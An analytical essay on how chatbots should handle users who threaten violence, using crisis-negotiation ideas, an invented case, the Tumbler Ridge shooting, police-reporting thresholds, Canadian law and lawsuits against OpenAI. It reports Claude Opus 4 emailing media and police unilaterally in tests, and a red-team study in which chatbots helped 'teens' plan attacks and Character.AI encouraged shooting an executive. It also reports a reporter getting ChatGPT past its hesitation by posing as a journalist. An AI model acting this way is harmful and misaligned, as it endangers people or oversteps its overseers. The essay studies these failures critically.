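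At a siege, the small step might be putting the knife down on the worktop. In a chat, it should put distance or time between the man and the victim, so he could give his car keys to a neighbour or agree to stay where he is until morning. Negotiators like small requests partly because someone who has agreed to one may come to see himself as cooperative. But in Anthropic's rules on manipulation, Askell and Carlsmith forbid Claude to use persuasion techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Asking him to hand over his keys is fine because he can't drive to her house without them, whereas asking him to fetch a glass of water just to get him used to saying yes is closer to manipulation.

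The model should also help him find someone to call now. For suicide and self-harm, Anthropic wants Claude to point people to helplines, professionals, or trusted friends or family. The same list mostly works for threats to others, but the model has to be more careful about which friend or relative it suggests. It shouldn't send him to his ex-girlfriend, or to a friend who thinks she deserves to be hurt. "Who's good at calming you down?" is a better question than "is there anyone you can talk to?". If the model suggests a helpline, it can't promise that the call will stay private, because that depends on the helpline and on what he says.

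Threats and lectures are as unhelpful in a chat as they are at a siege. "You'll go to prison for this" is probably true, but the person already knows it, and opening with it sounds confrontational. Askell and Carlsmith bar Claude from issuing threats, creating false urgency or exploiting emotions, and they count unrequested moralizing as a failure. They allow appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant, so if the person has mentioned a daughter, the model may ask what would happen to her.

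Some of the negotiator's methods don't carry over to a model. Gary Noesner falsely promised a helicopter at Sperryville, and the lie helped save two people, but if Claude did the same it would break Anthropic's rule that it should basically never lie. An "I" message such as "I get worried when you shout" raises the question of whether a model worries. The model can make the same point by describing the situation instead, with a sentence such as "What you've just written is dangerous for her."

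### An invented conversation

Suppose Dan tells a chatbot that his ex-girlfriend, Leah, has moved another man into "my house" and that he is going to kill her. The model replies: "You sound furious, and maybe hurt as well. I won't help you harm her, but we can talk about what happened. Are you thinking of killing her tonight?" This reply names Dan's apparent emotions, briefly refuses practical help and asks directly about his intent. It doesn't address "my house" because the model can't tell whose house it is, and agreeing would mean taking his side.

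Dan answers that he doesn't know, and that he wants her to see what she has done to him. "You want her to know how much pain you're in," the model writes. "Where are you now, and is there anything with you that you could hurt her with?" The first sentence acknowledges Dan's pain without repeating his accusation. The second asks directly about his access to a weapon.

Dan writes back that he is at home, his father's shotgun is in the car, and Leah gets off work at eleven. By this point, the fifth turn of the conversation, talk alone is not enough, because Dan has an intended victim, a gun, a car and a time when he knows where she will be. Some of that may be untrue, but the model can't check it, and a delay could put Leah in danger. If the developer has given the model a way to alert a human reviewer, it should use it before replying.

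The model should still reply. It writes, "Please don't drive anywhere tonight. Is there someone nearby who could take your car keys? If you feel you're about to go, call 911 first and tell them you're afraid you'll hurt someone." The model is asking for a small step that adds distance, trying to find someone he can turn to now, and giving the emergency referral that Claude's constitution requires. It asks about the keys rather than the gun because he would have to pick up the gun to move it.

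Dan says his sister lives next door but would call the police. Then he asks, "Are you going to?" The model answers, "I can't phone anyone. I've asked someone at the company to look at this chat, and I don't know what they'll decide. Your sister may call the police, and I still think you should take her the keys now. You don't have to explain everything at the door." The model makes no threat and no promise it can't keep, and its last sentence makes the small step a little easier to take.

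The honest answer is risky because Dan may close the app when he reads it. A vaguer one, such as "people may sometimes see these chats", would be technically true and probably keep him in the chat longer. But Askell and Carlsmith rule out using technically true statements to create false impressions, and Dan asked a direct question. A negotiator outside a house rarely has this problem, because the man inside can see the police cars.

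After that, Dan stops writing. He may be at his sister's door, or he may be in the car.

### Delay without a cordon

Police at a siege can use an hour of conversation to learn more while the man stays where he is. If the model talks with Dan for an hour, it will be twenty past ten, with the gun still in the car and Leah still due to finish at eleven. Dan had to wait for her anyway, so if he means to carry out his threat, the model has helped him pass the time without delaying him.

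The most serious objection to borrowing from negotiators is that their method assumes containment, while a chat user is free to leave. A user planning an attack could buy a rifle and discuss his feelings with a chatbot on the same day. He may keep talking between steps, as Zhou did for two months, without the talking slowing him down at all.

Delay still has value when a person is acting on impulse. While a man is typing in his kitchen, he isn't driving to his target, and by the time he has told the whole story he may be able to think about tomorrow. The studies Grubb reviewed give some reason to hope so.

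For anyone more determined, the value of delay depends on what other people do in the meantime. Suppose a reviewer reads Dan's message about the shotgun at half past nine and the police reach Leah's workplace by a quarter to eleven. Keeping him at the keyboard until then could save her life. If nobody reads the message until morning, the conversation can have helped only through its effect on his mood. The few cases on the public record took days. A company that wants its model to keep such a person talking therefore needs reviewers who can act within the hour, and outsiders can't tell whether any company has them.

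Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude need not act as if it were the last line of defence, because Anthropic and the businesses that use Claude can have their own safeguards. That is reasonable where such safeguards exist. In a small companion app with no reviewers, the model's reply may be the only thing keeping Dan from Leah's workplace, and a long, kind conversation could falsely reassure everyone.

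A negotiator also has many other advantages over the model. She talks to Dan by voice, so she can hear that he is drunk, or that a woman is crying in the next room. She can use silence, whereas an ordinary chatbot that says nothing has just not replied. She can also ring him back when he goes quiet, which the chatbot can't do. Her colleagues can talk to his sister, whereas the model has only Dan's own account of himself. They can also tell the negotiator when she is getting drawn into an argument, and take over when she is tired.

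She can also arrange things, such as a safe way for a frightened man to come out past the officers. A model can't send a car or promise Dan anything about the police. That matters less than it first appears, since bargaining decides few sieges and Dan isn't asking for anything. Simon Wells's reality check, that the man will have to come out at some stage, works because it is true. The model can't truthfully tell Dan this, because there is no cordon around him.

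Supporters of the keep-talking position reply that most people who write threats are in distress and have no plan. This is very likely right, though nobody has published a count. Askell and Carlsmith usefully suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and pick the reply that would be best across all of them.

Suppose 1,000 people send Dan's first message and five of them would attack someone (these figures are made up). A calm reply and a direct question may do the other 995 some good. They give the five no practical help, and a refusal wouldn't have stopped them. For the opening message, this largely answers the objection. The worry about delay is a weak reason to end the conversation, though it is a good reason not to rely on talk.

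The answer gets weaker as the conversation goes on. Say the model asks all 1,000 about their plans, and 30 reply that they have a weapon and mean to go tonight. Four of the five real attackers are among them, and the fifth lied. Each of the 30 now has a more than one in eight chance of attacking someone, up from one in 200 at the start. Most of the 30 are still people in distress who don't really intend to act, but it would be reckless to treat them all that way. The model singled out these 30 by asking questions, which it could not have done if it had refused at the first message. But Leah is safer only if somebody sees the replies in time.

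## The case for refusing and ending the conversation

A model that keeps Dan talking has to be good at it. Even a police negotiator can make things worse, as happened at Oceanside. A chatbot may also be having the same conversation with many angry people at once.

People who favour ending the chat want a simpler response, in which the model refuses, tells Dan where he can find help, and stops. A company can check fairly easily whether its model does this, because the refusal is in the transcript. It is much harder to check whether a model has calmed someone, because the company would need to know what that person did after the chat.

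They also worry about what long conversations do to the user. A man who describes the same attack every evening for a month may be venting, but he may also be rehearsing, which is how the sheriff's deputy interpreted Darren Zhou's messages. A sympathetic listener could make the fantasy more absorbing. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, the family of a child wounded at Tumbler Ridge similarly alleges that ChatGPT took on the role of the attacker's counsellor, confidant and ally, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*.

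A longer conversation also gives the user more chances to extract practical help. Suppose a model wrongly gives such help in 2 of every 100 attempts (an invented figure). A user who tries ten times has about an 18 per cent chance of getting help at least once, and one who tries fifty times has about a 64 per cent chance. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, which they aren't, because the user learns from each refusal which wording to avoid, though the model may also become more likely to refuse as the requests accumulate.

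The weakest argument for ending the chat is probably that it might show the user he has crossed a line. If the model keeps chatting pleasantly after "I'm going to kill her", he may conclude that this is an ordinary thing to say. A friend who walked out of the room at that point might make him stop and reconsider, because he cares what the friend thinks, but he may see a notice on a screen as a company protecting itself.

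### OpenAI's plan

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when the chat shows signs that someone is fixating on violence or seriously harming another person. OpenAI may also temporarily suspend users whose chats keep ending this way. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that the new safeguards would start rolling out "in the next few weeks". OpenAI gave no dates for individual safeguards, and it is unclear whether the chat-ending feature had reached users by early December.

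Under Anthropic's rule, by contrast, Claude should stay in the conversation when someone may be in imminent danger. But the two companies' rules may differ less than this suggests. The word "fixating" in OpenAI's rule suggests a pattern, and Dan's first message is a single threat, so ChatGPT might well keep talking to him and end the chat only if he kept returning to the idea of killing Leah.

It is hard to be sure, because OpenAI has not defined the warning signs. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that the company is still working on how to recognise them reliably and is consulting experts in mental health and violence prevention. One hard case is a mother who keeps picturing herself harming her baby because the image frightens her. Software could easily mistake this for fixation and end the chat, and after a few more attempts she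 might lose access to her account too.

OpenAI could answer that wrongly ending a chat is a much smaller mistake than wrongly sending the police. That is true for most people. A novelist will be annoyed and open a new chat. But the mother may never have told anyone else about her thoughts, and if the chat ends, she may decide they are as monstrous as she feared.

Under the same plan, ChatGPT will share fewer details of earlier mass attacks and their perpetrators, including details that anyone could find elsewhere online. It will not reconstruct an attack or compare in detail how much harm different attacks did. Users can still ask how an attack affected victims and communities, and how to spot warning signs. These limits apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking. This makes ChatGPT less useful to historians, but it removes the need to judge whether a user really is a historian.

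OpenAI's more general guidance does not settle whether a model should stay in the conversation. The company's Model Spec describes how it wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version, since revised, set the goal of preventing them from causing serious harm "to users or others" (OpenAI, 2025). That goal clearly rules out helping with an attack. A model that closes the chat gives Dan no such help, but closing it could still cause harm if another half hour of talk would have kept him at home.

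### The test of ten chatbots

Much of the pressure for firmer refusals comes from a study that CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate published on 11 March 2026. In November and December 2025, their researchers set up accounts as 13-year-old boys and tested ten chatbots on 18 scenarios. Nine were set in the United States and nine in Ireland, and they included school attacks, assassinations and bombings, according to Hart's *Chatbots encouraged ‘teens’ to plan shootings in study*.

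According to Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*, each conversation had two prompts that suggested the user was thinking about violence and two more that asked for help with it. One conversation moved from getting back at bullies to famous school shooters, then to a map of a particular school and where to buy a gun. The researchers ran each combination twice and collected 720 responses, or 72 per chatbot. The table gives the share of responses in which each chatbot provided what they called actionable help.

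| Chatbot | Responses that gave actionable help |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100% |
| Meta AI | 97% |
| ChatGPT | 61% |
| Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek, Character.AI and Replika | More than half, for each |
| Snapchat's My AI | Less than half |
| Claude | 31% |

The ChatGPT figure comes from Harici's *AI chatbots including ChatGPT and DeepSeek helped users plan violent attacks*, and the Claude figure comes from Voronoi, which also gives Claude's refusal rate as 68 per cent. The ten chatbots together helped about three-quarters of the time and discouraged violence in only 12 per cent of responses, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Claude discouraged it in 76 per cent. The other nine averaged roughly 5 per cent, so most of them hardly ever tried to talk the boy out of it.

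Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, went further and encouraged violence in seven responses. In one, it suggested using a gun on the chief executive of a health insurance company. In six of the seven, it also offered help planning an attack.

The researchers counted a wide range of answers as actionable, including guidance about locations, and Voronoi notes that not all of these answers gave full instructions. Many 13-year-olds have innocent reasons to want a map of a high school. Providing one looks bad only because of the earlier questions, and the test largely measured whether the chatbots connected the request to them. With 72 scripted responses each, a gap of a few points between two products means little, but the gap between Claude and Perplexity is far too wide to be luck.

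Kaun (2026), who presented the Center's findings, said Claude's results prove that such guardrails are technically possible and that most companies choose not to use them. The figures are now a year old. Google and OpenAI said they had introduced newer models since the test, and Meta said it had made a fix. The researchers wondered whether Claude would do as well again, because Anthropic had since rolled back a long-standing safety pledge.

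Futurism recounts that a reporter named Follman later tried something similar, planning a fake attack with ChatGPT after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. When ChatGPT hesitated, he could easily get it to continue, for instance by saying that he was a journalist. OpenAI replied that it had already strengthened its safeguards. One reporter's experiment can't show how often this happens or how ChatGPT behaves after the October changes. But it suggests why OpenAI might want limits that apply regardless of the user's reason for asking. Claiming to be a journalist should no longer work, at least when the subject is past attacks.

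### Refusing help without ending the talk

Imran Ahmed of the Center called for immediate and total refusal of requests for weapons, tactics and targets. The test provides no evidence that the model should also end the conversation. The researchers recorded whether each chatbot helped, refused or discouraged. They did not compare people whose chats had ended with people whose chats continued, and no one in the test actually intended violence.

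If anything, Claude's results count against ending the conversation, because Claude did best without doing so. In one scenario the researcher, posing as a boy, asked about revenge on bullies, then school stabbings, then a particular school's map, and finally where to buy knives in the same city. Claude declined, listed the concerning questions, and gave contact details for crisis services, but it left the conversation open so the boy could reply.

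Refusing and discouraging are also different skills. Claude refused in 49 of its 72 responses but discouraged violence in about 55 (76 per cent), so in at least a few cases it seems to have argued against violence while still giving useful help. A model can fail in the opposite way too, by refusing flatly and leaving the boy as angry as he was.

A negotiator would find fault even with Claude's reply about the knives. Claude repeated the evidence to the boy and told him it had "serious concerns" about his intentions, but asked him nothing. If he had been real and bullies had been making his life miserable, he would have come away with only an accusation and some phone numbers. Claude could have asked "Has somebody hurt you?" without giving him any help with an attack.

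Ending the chat can also make the next refusal less likely. Claude had grounds to treat the question about knives as dangerous because it could see the three questions before it. If the boy starts a new chat with that question, it could just as easily be about a camping trip, unless the company carries the warning over from the old chat. OpenAI seems to have anticipated this, and says ChatGPT will be more careful with information that someone could misuse when the user's recent chats show warning signs. Pausing the account would also stop him for a while. But a small app that stores nothing between chats might do better to leave the suspicious chat open.

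The model could instead narrow the conversation. Once Dan has threatened Leah, it could refuse to discuss anything except how he is and how he will get through the night. It would give no directions or opening hours, and it wouldn't help him write to her. This removes most of his opportunities to extract help, and the risk of his doing so was the best practical reason for ending the chat. It does less about fixation, since Dan could still go over his grievance for hours. The model would have to refuse to discuss it again and say something like, "We've talked about what Leah did. Have you been next door to your sister yet?"

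Some users give the model good reason to end the conversation. If a man shows no distress and is rewording the same request for the ninth time, continuing only gives him more attempts.

Some chatbots should stop early too. The argument for keeping Dan talking depends on a competent listener, and he should not be kept talking to a character that recommends using a gun. If a developer has never tested how its model handles threats, it would be safer to have the model refuse, give the emergency number and end the chat. The case for stopping early weakens as models get better at these conversations, and its strength varied across the ten products in the test.

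### After the chat closes

Crisis negotiators would object that ending the chat abruptly could make Dan angrier, as an ultimatum can at a siege. He is furious because, as he sees it, Leah has shut him out and replaced him with another man. If the chat closes while he is explaining this, he may feel shut out again, which could confirm his grievance and leave him alone with it.

Supporters of ending the chat reply that the model was never the right listener, and that it can point Dan to a person before it stops. His sister can hear how drunk he is and sit with him until he falls asleep. This is a good answer if he reaches her. But she may be out, or a crisis line may keep him waiting, and once the chat is closed Dan can't come back to tell the model. If the model refers him to someone, it should probably stay until he says he has reached somebody.

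Stopping early also gives a reviewer less information. If the model had ended Dan's chat after his first message, nobody would have learned about the shotgun.

The disagreement is harder to settle because no one knows what people do after a chatbot shuts them out. Security Management reports that the Tumbler Ridge attacker got around OpenAI's ban by opening a second account and kept talking to ChatGPT before the shooting. A determined person can therefore come back, but we can't tell from one case how many others cooled off or took the same plan to a different chatbot.

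OpenAI could learn some of what users do after it ends a conversation. If its software scores chats for signs of fixation and ends those above a certain score, the company could compare users just above that score with users just below it, who are probably very similar. It could see whether the users it cut off return within the hour with the same request, come back calmer, or don't come back, but not what they do offline.

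OpenAI has not yet published how many chats ChatGPT has ended or how many accounts it has paused or banned. It has promised a first Community Safety Report in early 2027, with data and anonymised examples from the second half of 2026. A count of ended chats alone would be of little use, because it would not show whether people calmed down or opened another app.

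## The cases for early and for restrained reporting to police

OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account about eight months before she killed anyone, and told nobody outside the company. Much of the argument about when a company should call the police concerns that decision.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She had described scenarios involving gun violence, and the company banned the account. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) recounts press reports that staff debated whether to alert the police and decided against it. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that one of the later lawsuits alleges OpenAI rejected two recommendations to refer her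 to Canadian police. OpenAI says its reviewers did not see credible and imminent planning.

Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who come back, but it missed her.

On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and brother at home, then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself, according to Chiang (2026), in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*. The attack injured another 27 people, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

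OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting, as the force confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*. The company found the second account after police released the shooter's name. Ten days after the attack, the June ban became public, and Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa and said afterwards that they were disappointed.

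Two days after that meeting, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to the ministers. In the letter, quoted in Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*, she promised better detection of returning users, regular checks on the thresholds in the automated systems, and direct contacts with Canadian police. She also wrote that OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria "several months ago", and that under the new criteria it would refer the June account "if it were discovered today".

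If O'Leary's timing is right, OpenAI changed its criteria before the shooting, while it still had a record of the banned account. She did not say whether OpenAI then applied the new criteria to people it had already banned. That would have been an obvious step, since the bans had already narrowed the list. Global News asked OpenAI for the date of the change and got no answer.

In a letter to the town in April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

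Eby believes a call in June could have prevented the attack, though nobody can know. The police would have had eight months to act, but they might have found no crime to charge, and one visit to the house might have changed nothing.

### How OpenAI decides, and what changed

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published two months after the ban, describes a short process. The version OpenAI published in April 2026, after the shooting, adds a stage and uses firmer wording.

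| Step | August 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Systems pick out users who are planning to harm others | Several tools do this, including classifiers (software that sorts text into categories), reasoning models and blocklists |
| Human review | A small team trained on OpenAI's usage policies can ban the account | Trained staff also look at behaviour over time, and can dismiss the case, ban the user or escalate |
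| Deeper investigation | None described | Investigators assess a limited number of cases against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones |
| Referral | OpenAI "may refer" an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others | OpenAI notifies the police of an imminent and credible risk of harm to others |

In the invented case of Dan, who wants to kill his ex-girlfriend, Leah, a classifier would flag his first message. A reviewer would read on to the shotgun in the car and the time Leah finishes work, and would escalate the case. An investigator would then assess it against the criteria and, ideally, call the police. The April post does not give the criteria or a time limit for any step, and Dan's case allows about an hour and a half for the whole process.

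Changing "may refer" to "notify" makes a referral sound less optional. The larger change is in what a user has to reveal before being referred. Reviewers apparently used to look for something like a plan, with a target, a means and a time. OpenAI now accepts that someone may be about to attack without ever discussing these with ChatGPT.

Dan supplied all three, so he would probably have qualified under either version. Suppose instead that a user spends every night for three weeks describing shooting people at a school, and asks how long police usually take to arrive, but never names a school, a gun or a date. Under the older approach, reviewers would probably have only banned the user, but now they can also refer the user to police if they think an attack may be close.

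The danger still has to look imminent, so when the user has given no date, reviewers have to infer the timing from other signs, such as a change of mood or a recent purchase. OpenAI is confident that the June account would now qualify, although the attack came eight months later. The reviewers could not have known when the attack would come, and a risk can look imminent without violence following soon. But if her account meets the test, "imminent" covers much more than most readers of the published sentence would guess.

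### What other companies tell their users

Anthropic says it gives governments user data only in response to valid legal process, such as a warrant, except in emergencies where quick disclosure may prevent imminent physical harm or death. This policy covers requests from the authorities, but users can't learn from it when Anthropic will contact the police without being asked, as it did over the threats to its headquarters and to Dario Amodei.

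Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* matters more for those cases. The version in force since 8 July 2026 reportedly lets the company share personal data with the authorities when it believes in good faith that doing so is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or property. The July changes apply only to consumer accounts, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026), so different terms cover people who use Claude through an employer or another company's app.

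On paper this is broader than OpenAI's threshold, because the harm need not be imminent and damage to property can be enough. But it permits Anthropic to report Dan without requiring it to, so Dan and Leah can't predict whether Anthropic will.

Google and Meta have long had similar clauses in their general terms. Google's covers protecting the public from harm, and Meta's covers genuine risks of physical harm. The privacy policies of Character.AI and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, have also contained broad safety clauses. Companies wrote much of this language with email and social media in mind, and it too allows them to make a report without committing them to do so.

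### The case for reporting early

A company that reads Dan's messages knows about the shotgun. The police may know that a neighbour called them in March, his sister may know that he has stopped sleeping, and Leah may have seen his car outside her work on Tuesday. Each has a reason to worry, but none has all of this information. Threat assessors combine such information, so they want to hear about a worrying person early. If the company waits until the chat alone proves the danger, nobody can compare the chat with what the others know in the meantime.

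Early warning also allows gentler responses. Eight months before an attack, a school counsellor can meet a student or relatives can move the guns out of the house, but an hour before it, the only useful response is armed police. People who favour early reporting think that waiting until an attack is imminent wastes the period when help is most likely to work.

To those who favor early reporting, banning a user without telling the police looks particularly bad. OpenAI judged Van Rootselaar's chats serious enough to ban her, which ended whatever influence ChatGPT had over her, but it didn't alert the police, and the people around her carried on as before. British Columbia's lawsuit alleges that a warning to the police could have prevented the shooting.

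Some of the evidence for this view comes from OpenAI's defence in court. According to Bot Mutiny, the company counts over 1,800 refusals in Van Rootselaar's chats with ChatGPT, and says the chatbot suggested professional help on over 500 occasions. The company also accuses the plaintiffs of quoting her conversations selectively. But the magazine *Mother Jones* found that ChatGPT had advised her on avoiding OpenAI's moderation and told her how to make a 3D-printed gun, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026).

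If OpenAI's figures are right, its model usually refused, but the user still went on to kill eight people. The model also identified more than 1,800 requests that it should refuse. Some of these may not have involved violence, but OpenAI could have counted them, and few people can have that many.

OpenAI also says that in autumn 2025, after a series of "safe completions" (replies that stay general where detail could be dangerous), she wrote that she disliked the new version and would use another AI. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 per cent. The company cites this to rebut a claim that its updates had made violent material easier to get. It is also a decent argument for reporting early, because a dangerous user may leave a more careful chatbot for a less careful one, and the company that knows most about her then learns nothing new.

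Canadian officials add that the companies shouldn't make this decision. Eby said they "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", especially when they face no consequences for missing one, and he wants the same minimum nationwide. In a statement from the Government of British Columbia (2026), his attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked for a clear national threshold for reporting credible threats and plans for harm.

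The weakness of the case for early reporting is that it depends heavily on one disaster. What happened with this account is widely known because eight people died, but OpenAI has not published what happened with the other people it banned for violence that summer. If nearly all of them harmed nobody, a rule that led OpenAI to report her would also have sent police to many harmless people. The number would depend on how well anyone can tell dangerous users from harmless ones.

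### The case for restraint

Civil-liberties groups also distrust the companies' judgement, but they expect companies to report too much. Luke Neilson is vice-president of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal campaign group. In an Epoch Times opinion piece about a Canadian bill to regulate chatbots, he argues that vague duties and large fines will lead companies to monitor users more and, to be safe, pass false positives to the police. The police could then read private conversations that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to see.

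Neilson expects users to respond by censoring themselves, even when they only want to discuss history, crime or their own mental health. OpenAI already scans conversations without a law requiring it, so some of what he fears has already happened. His argument about incentives is stronger. If a company can be fined for missing an attacker but pays nothing when officers frighten a harmless user, such as a novelist, it will report harmless users too.

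Reporting could also deter people from confiding in a chatbot. If the mother with frightening thoughts about her baby expects a reviewer to read the chat and perhaps send officers to her door, she may tell nobody, and her baby will be no safer. It is hard to estimate how many people would stay silent for this reason, because those who do leave no record.

OpenAI accepted a version of this argument for suicide. In August 2025 it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because of the "uniquely private nature" of conversations with ChatGPT. Those who want restraint can fairly ask why a man's thoughts about killing someone else are any less private. Protecting Dan's privacy may be justified when he endangers only himself, but it is much harder to justify when the danger is to Leah, who doesn't know about it and hasn't agreed to it.

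Police may also be the wrong people to send. They can arrest Dan or take him to hospital, but they can't treat him, and armed officers at his door may turn the situation into a siege. If he is frightened of his own thoughts, a mental health team or a friend he trusts would usually be better. This is a good objection to automatic referrals, but it is weaker on the night when Dan has loaded his car and chosen a time, because a therapist won't go to Leah's workplace to protect her.

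Privacy advocates also worry that if a company builds a quick way to report school shooters to the police, a government could later use it to get the names of protesters, or of women seeking abortions where that is a crime. A reporting threshold limited to death or serious injury would guard against this better than one that also covers property and "illegal activity".

Neither camp wants a company to apply a private standard that it can change without telling anyone, as OpenAI did at some point before February 2026. Both could support a published threshold, though they would disagree about where to set it.

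### Whether a model should ever make the call

Chatbots increasingly work as agents with access to email and other tools. If Dan's chatbot could send email, it could write to the police at twenty past nine, long before most reviewers would see his messages.

Anthropic's constitution opposes this for now. Askell and Carlsmith accept that a model might, in principle, be right to report severe misconduct to outsiders without permission after exhausting other options. But they want Claude to basically rule it out, because its judgement isn't good enough yet, mistakes could do great harm, and society has made no arrangements for such reports. Similarly, the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec said that when someone may be in imminent danger, the model should offer safety advice and emergency contacts but not try to contact third parties itself.

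Anthropic had seen what a model might do without such a rule. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, researchers gave the model access to a computer, told it to take initiative and showed it fictional wrongdoing by its users. It frequently took drastic action, which could include emailing the media and law enforcement, even though it had no reliable way to tell that the wrongdoing was fictional.

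The same problem would arise with threats. A man who wants armed police at his rival's house could log in under the rival's name and type a confession. He might fool a human reviewer too, but the reviewer can check the account's age, ask a colleague, and answer follow-up questions from the police. A flaw in a popular model also affects every conversation that triggers it, whereas a badly trained reviewer handles a few dozen cases a day.

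A developer can still authorise a model to raise an alarm. A school could set up its chatbot to alert the counsellor on duty when a pupil threatens someone, and say so on the first screen. The model would then be following a procedure that people designed and that users can know about. Alerting a reviewer inside the company, as in Dan's case, is similar and should be uncontroversial.

Leaving the decision to people doesn't guarantee a good one. People at OpenAI made the decision about Van Rootselaar, and the company has since apologised for it. If the complaint is accurate, at least one person recommended telling the police, and someone else had the power to refuse. So it matters which people decide, because reviewers who have read the chats may judge them differently from managers who are thinking about precedent, publicity or lawsuits.

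### What the law requires

In Canada, privacy law does not oblige private companies to report troubling behaviour to the police. On 10 June 2026 the federal government introduced the Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34), which would regulate chatbots as well as social media. The government's outline of the bill lists duties to act responsibly, protect children and make certain content inaccessible, but no duty to report (Government of Canada, 2026).

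The bill would, however, decide whether the model keeps talking. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the service must immediately interrupt the interaction and direct the user to a crisis service, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026). A person must be available there at that moment, so a recorded message or a long queue would not be enough. This is better than only giving Dan a phone number. But if "interrupt" means "end", the rule would have the same drawbacks as ending any conversation early. A good version would let the model stay in the conversation until Dan had reached the crisis worker.

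The bill's only requirement on police reporting is that each company describe, in a safety plan, any criteria and process it has for passing dangerous chats to the RCMP. A company with no process could apparently comply by saying so. GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms* notes that the new regulator could also issue guidance on when services should contact the police. Sharma welcomed the bill but said it fell short of the national threshold her government wanted.

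Neilson's warning about incentives therefore applies more to Sharma's proposal than to the bill. Under the bill, a company that failed to interrupt a chat could face a penalty of up to 10 million Canadian dollars or 3 per cent of global revenue, whichever is greater, with higher fines for the most serious offences. A mandatory threshold would add a penalty for failing to report.

The bill is not yet law. In early December, a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it can probably pass the version it wants, but it has left dozens of important issues to later regulations, as Geist complains in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026). The courts may also rule on it. Department of Justice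 Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) notes that the constitution's protection of free expression does not extend to threats of violence, while its protection against unreasonable searches covers privacy. A sincere threat may therefore get little protection as speech, but software that looks for threats also has to read people's diaries and short stories.

American federal law has long required online services to report child sexual abuse material they know about, but it imposes no similar general duty to report threats of violence. The Stored Communications Act limits what providers may disclose of their users' messages, though it lets them voluntarily disclose them to the authorities if they believe in good faith that there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users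 with suicidal thoughts, but not for users who threaten others.

European Union law is already closer to what Eby wants. Under the Digital Services Act, a hosting service that becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly inform the authorities. The duty covers likely future crimes as well as past ones. It requires only a suspicion, a lower bar than "imminent and credible". Lawmakers wrote it for services that store users' content, such as social networks, and whether it covers private conversations with a chatbot is unsettled.

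### The lawsuits

American judges may settle the question first because there is little legislation to go on. Seven lawsuits by victims' families were already before a federal court in California when school staff and people who were students on the day of the shooting filed 30 more in early September. The 37 claims are against OpenAI and Altman, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. Eby blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). British Columbia then sued OpenAI too, Moon (2026) reported on 22 September in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

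The victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the attacker. OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss in September (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It argues that the law did not require it to tell the police about the attacker's chats, in a motion that became public in less redacted form on 7 December. It denies having the special duty that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens a "readily identifiable person".

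OpenAI has a point about the comparison, since a therapist has met the patient, usually many times, and is trained to judge what he means. But OpenAI has a complete transcript and a staff of reviewers, which a therapist lacks, and it had already judged the account dangerous enough to ban. Even if a court extended the therapists' rule to chatbots, the rule would fit Dan's threat against Leah much better than violent scenarios with no named victim.

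OpenAI makes a similar argument in Florida, where a widow is suing over the shooting at Florida State University. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The argument is stronger in this case if his questions looked as ordinary as the one about when the student union was busiest. The widow replies that the constitutional right to free speech cannot protect the company's conduct, Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports.

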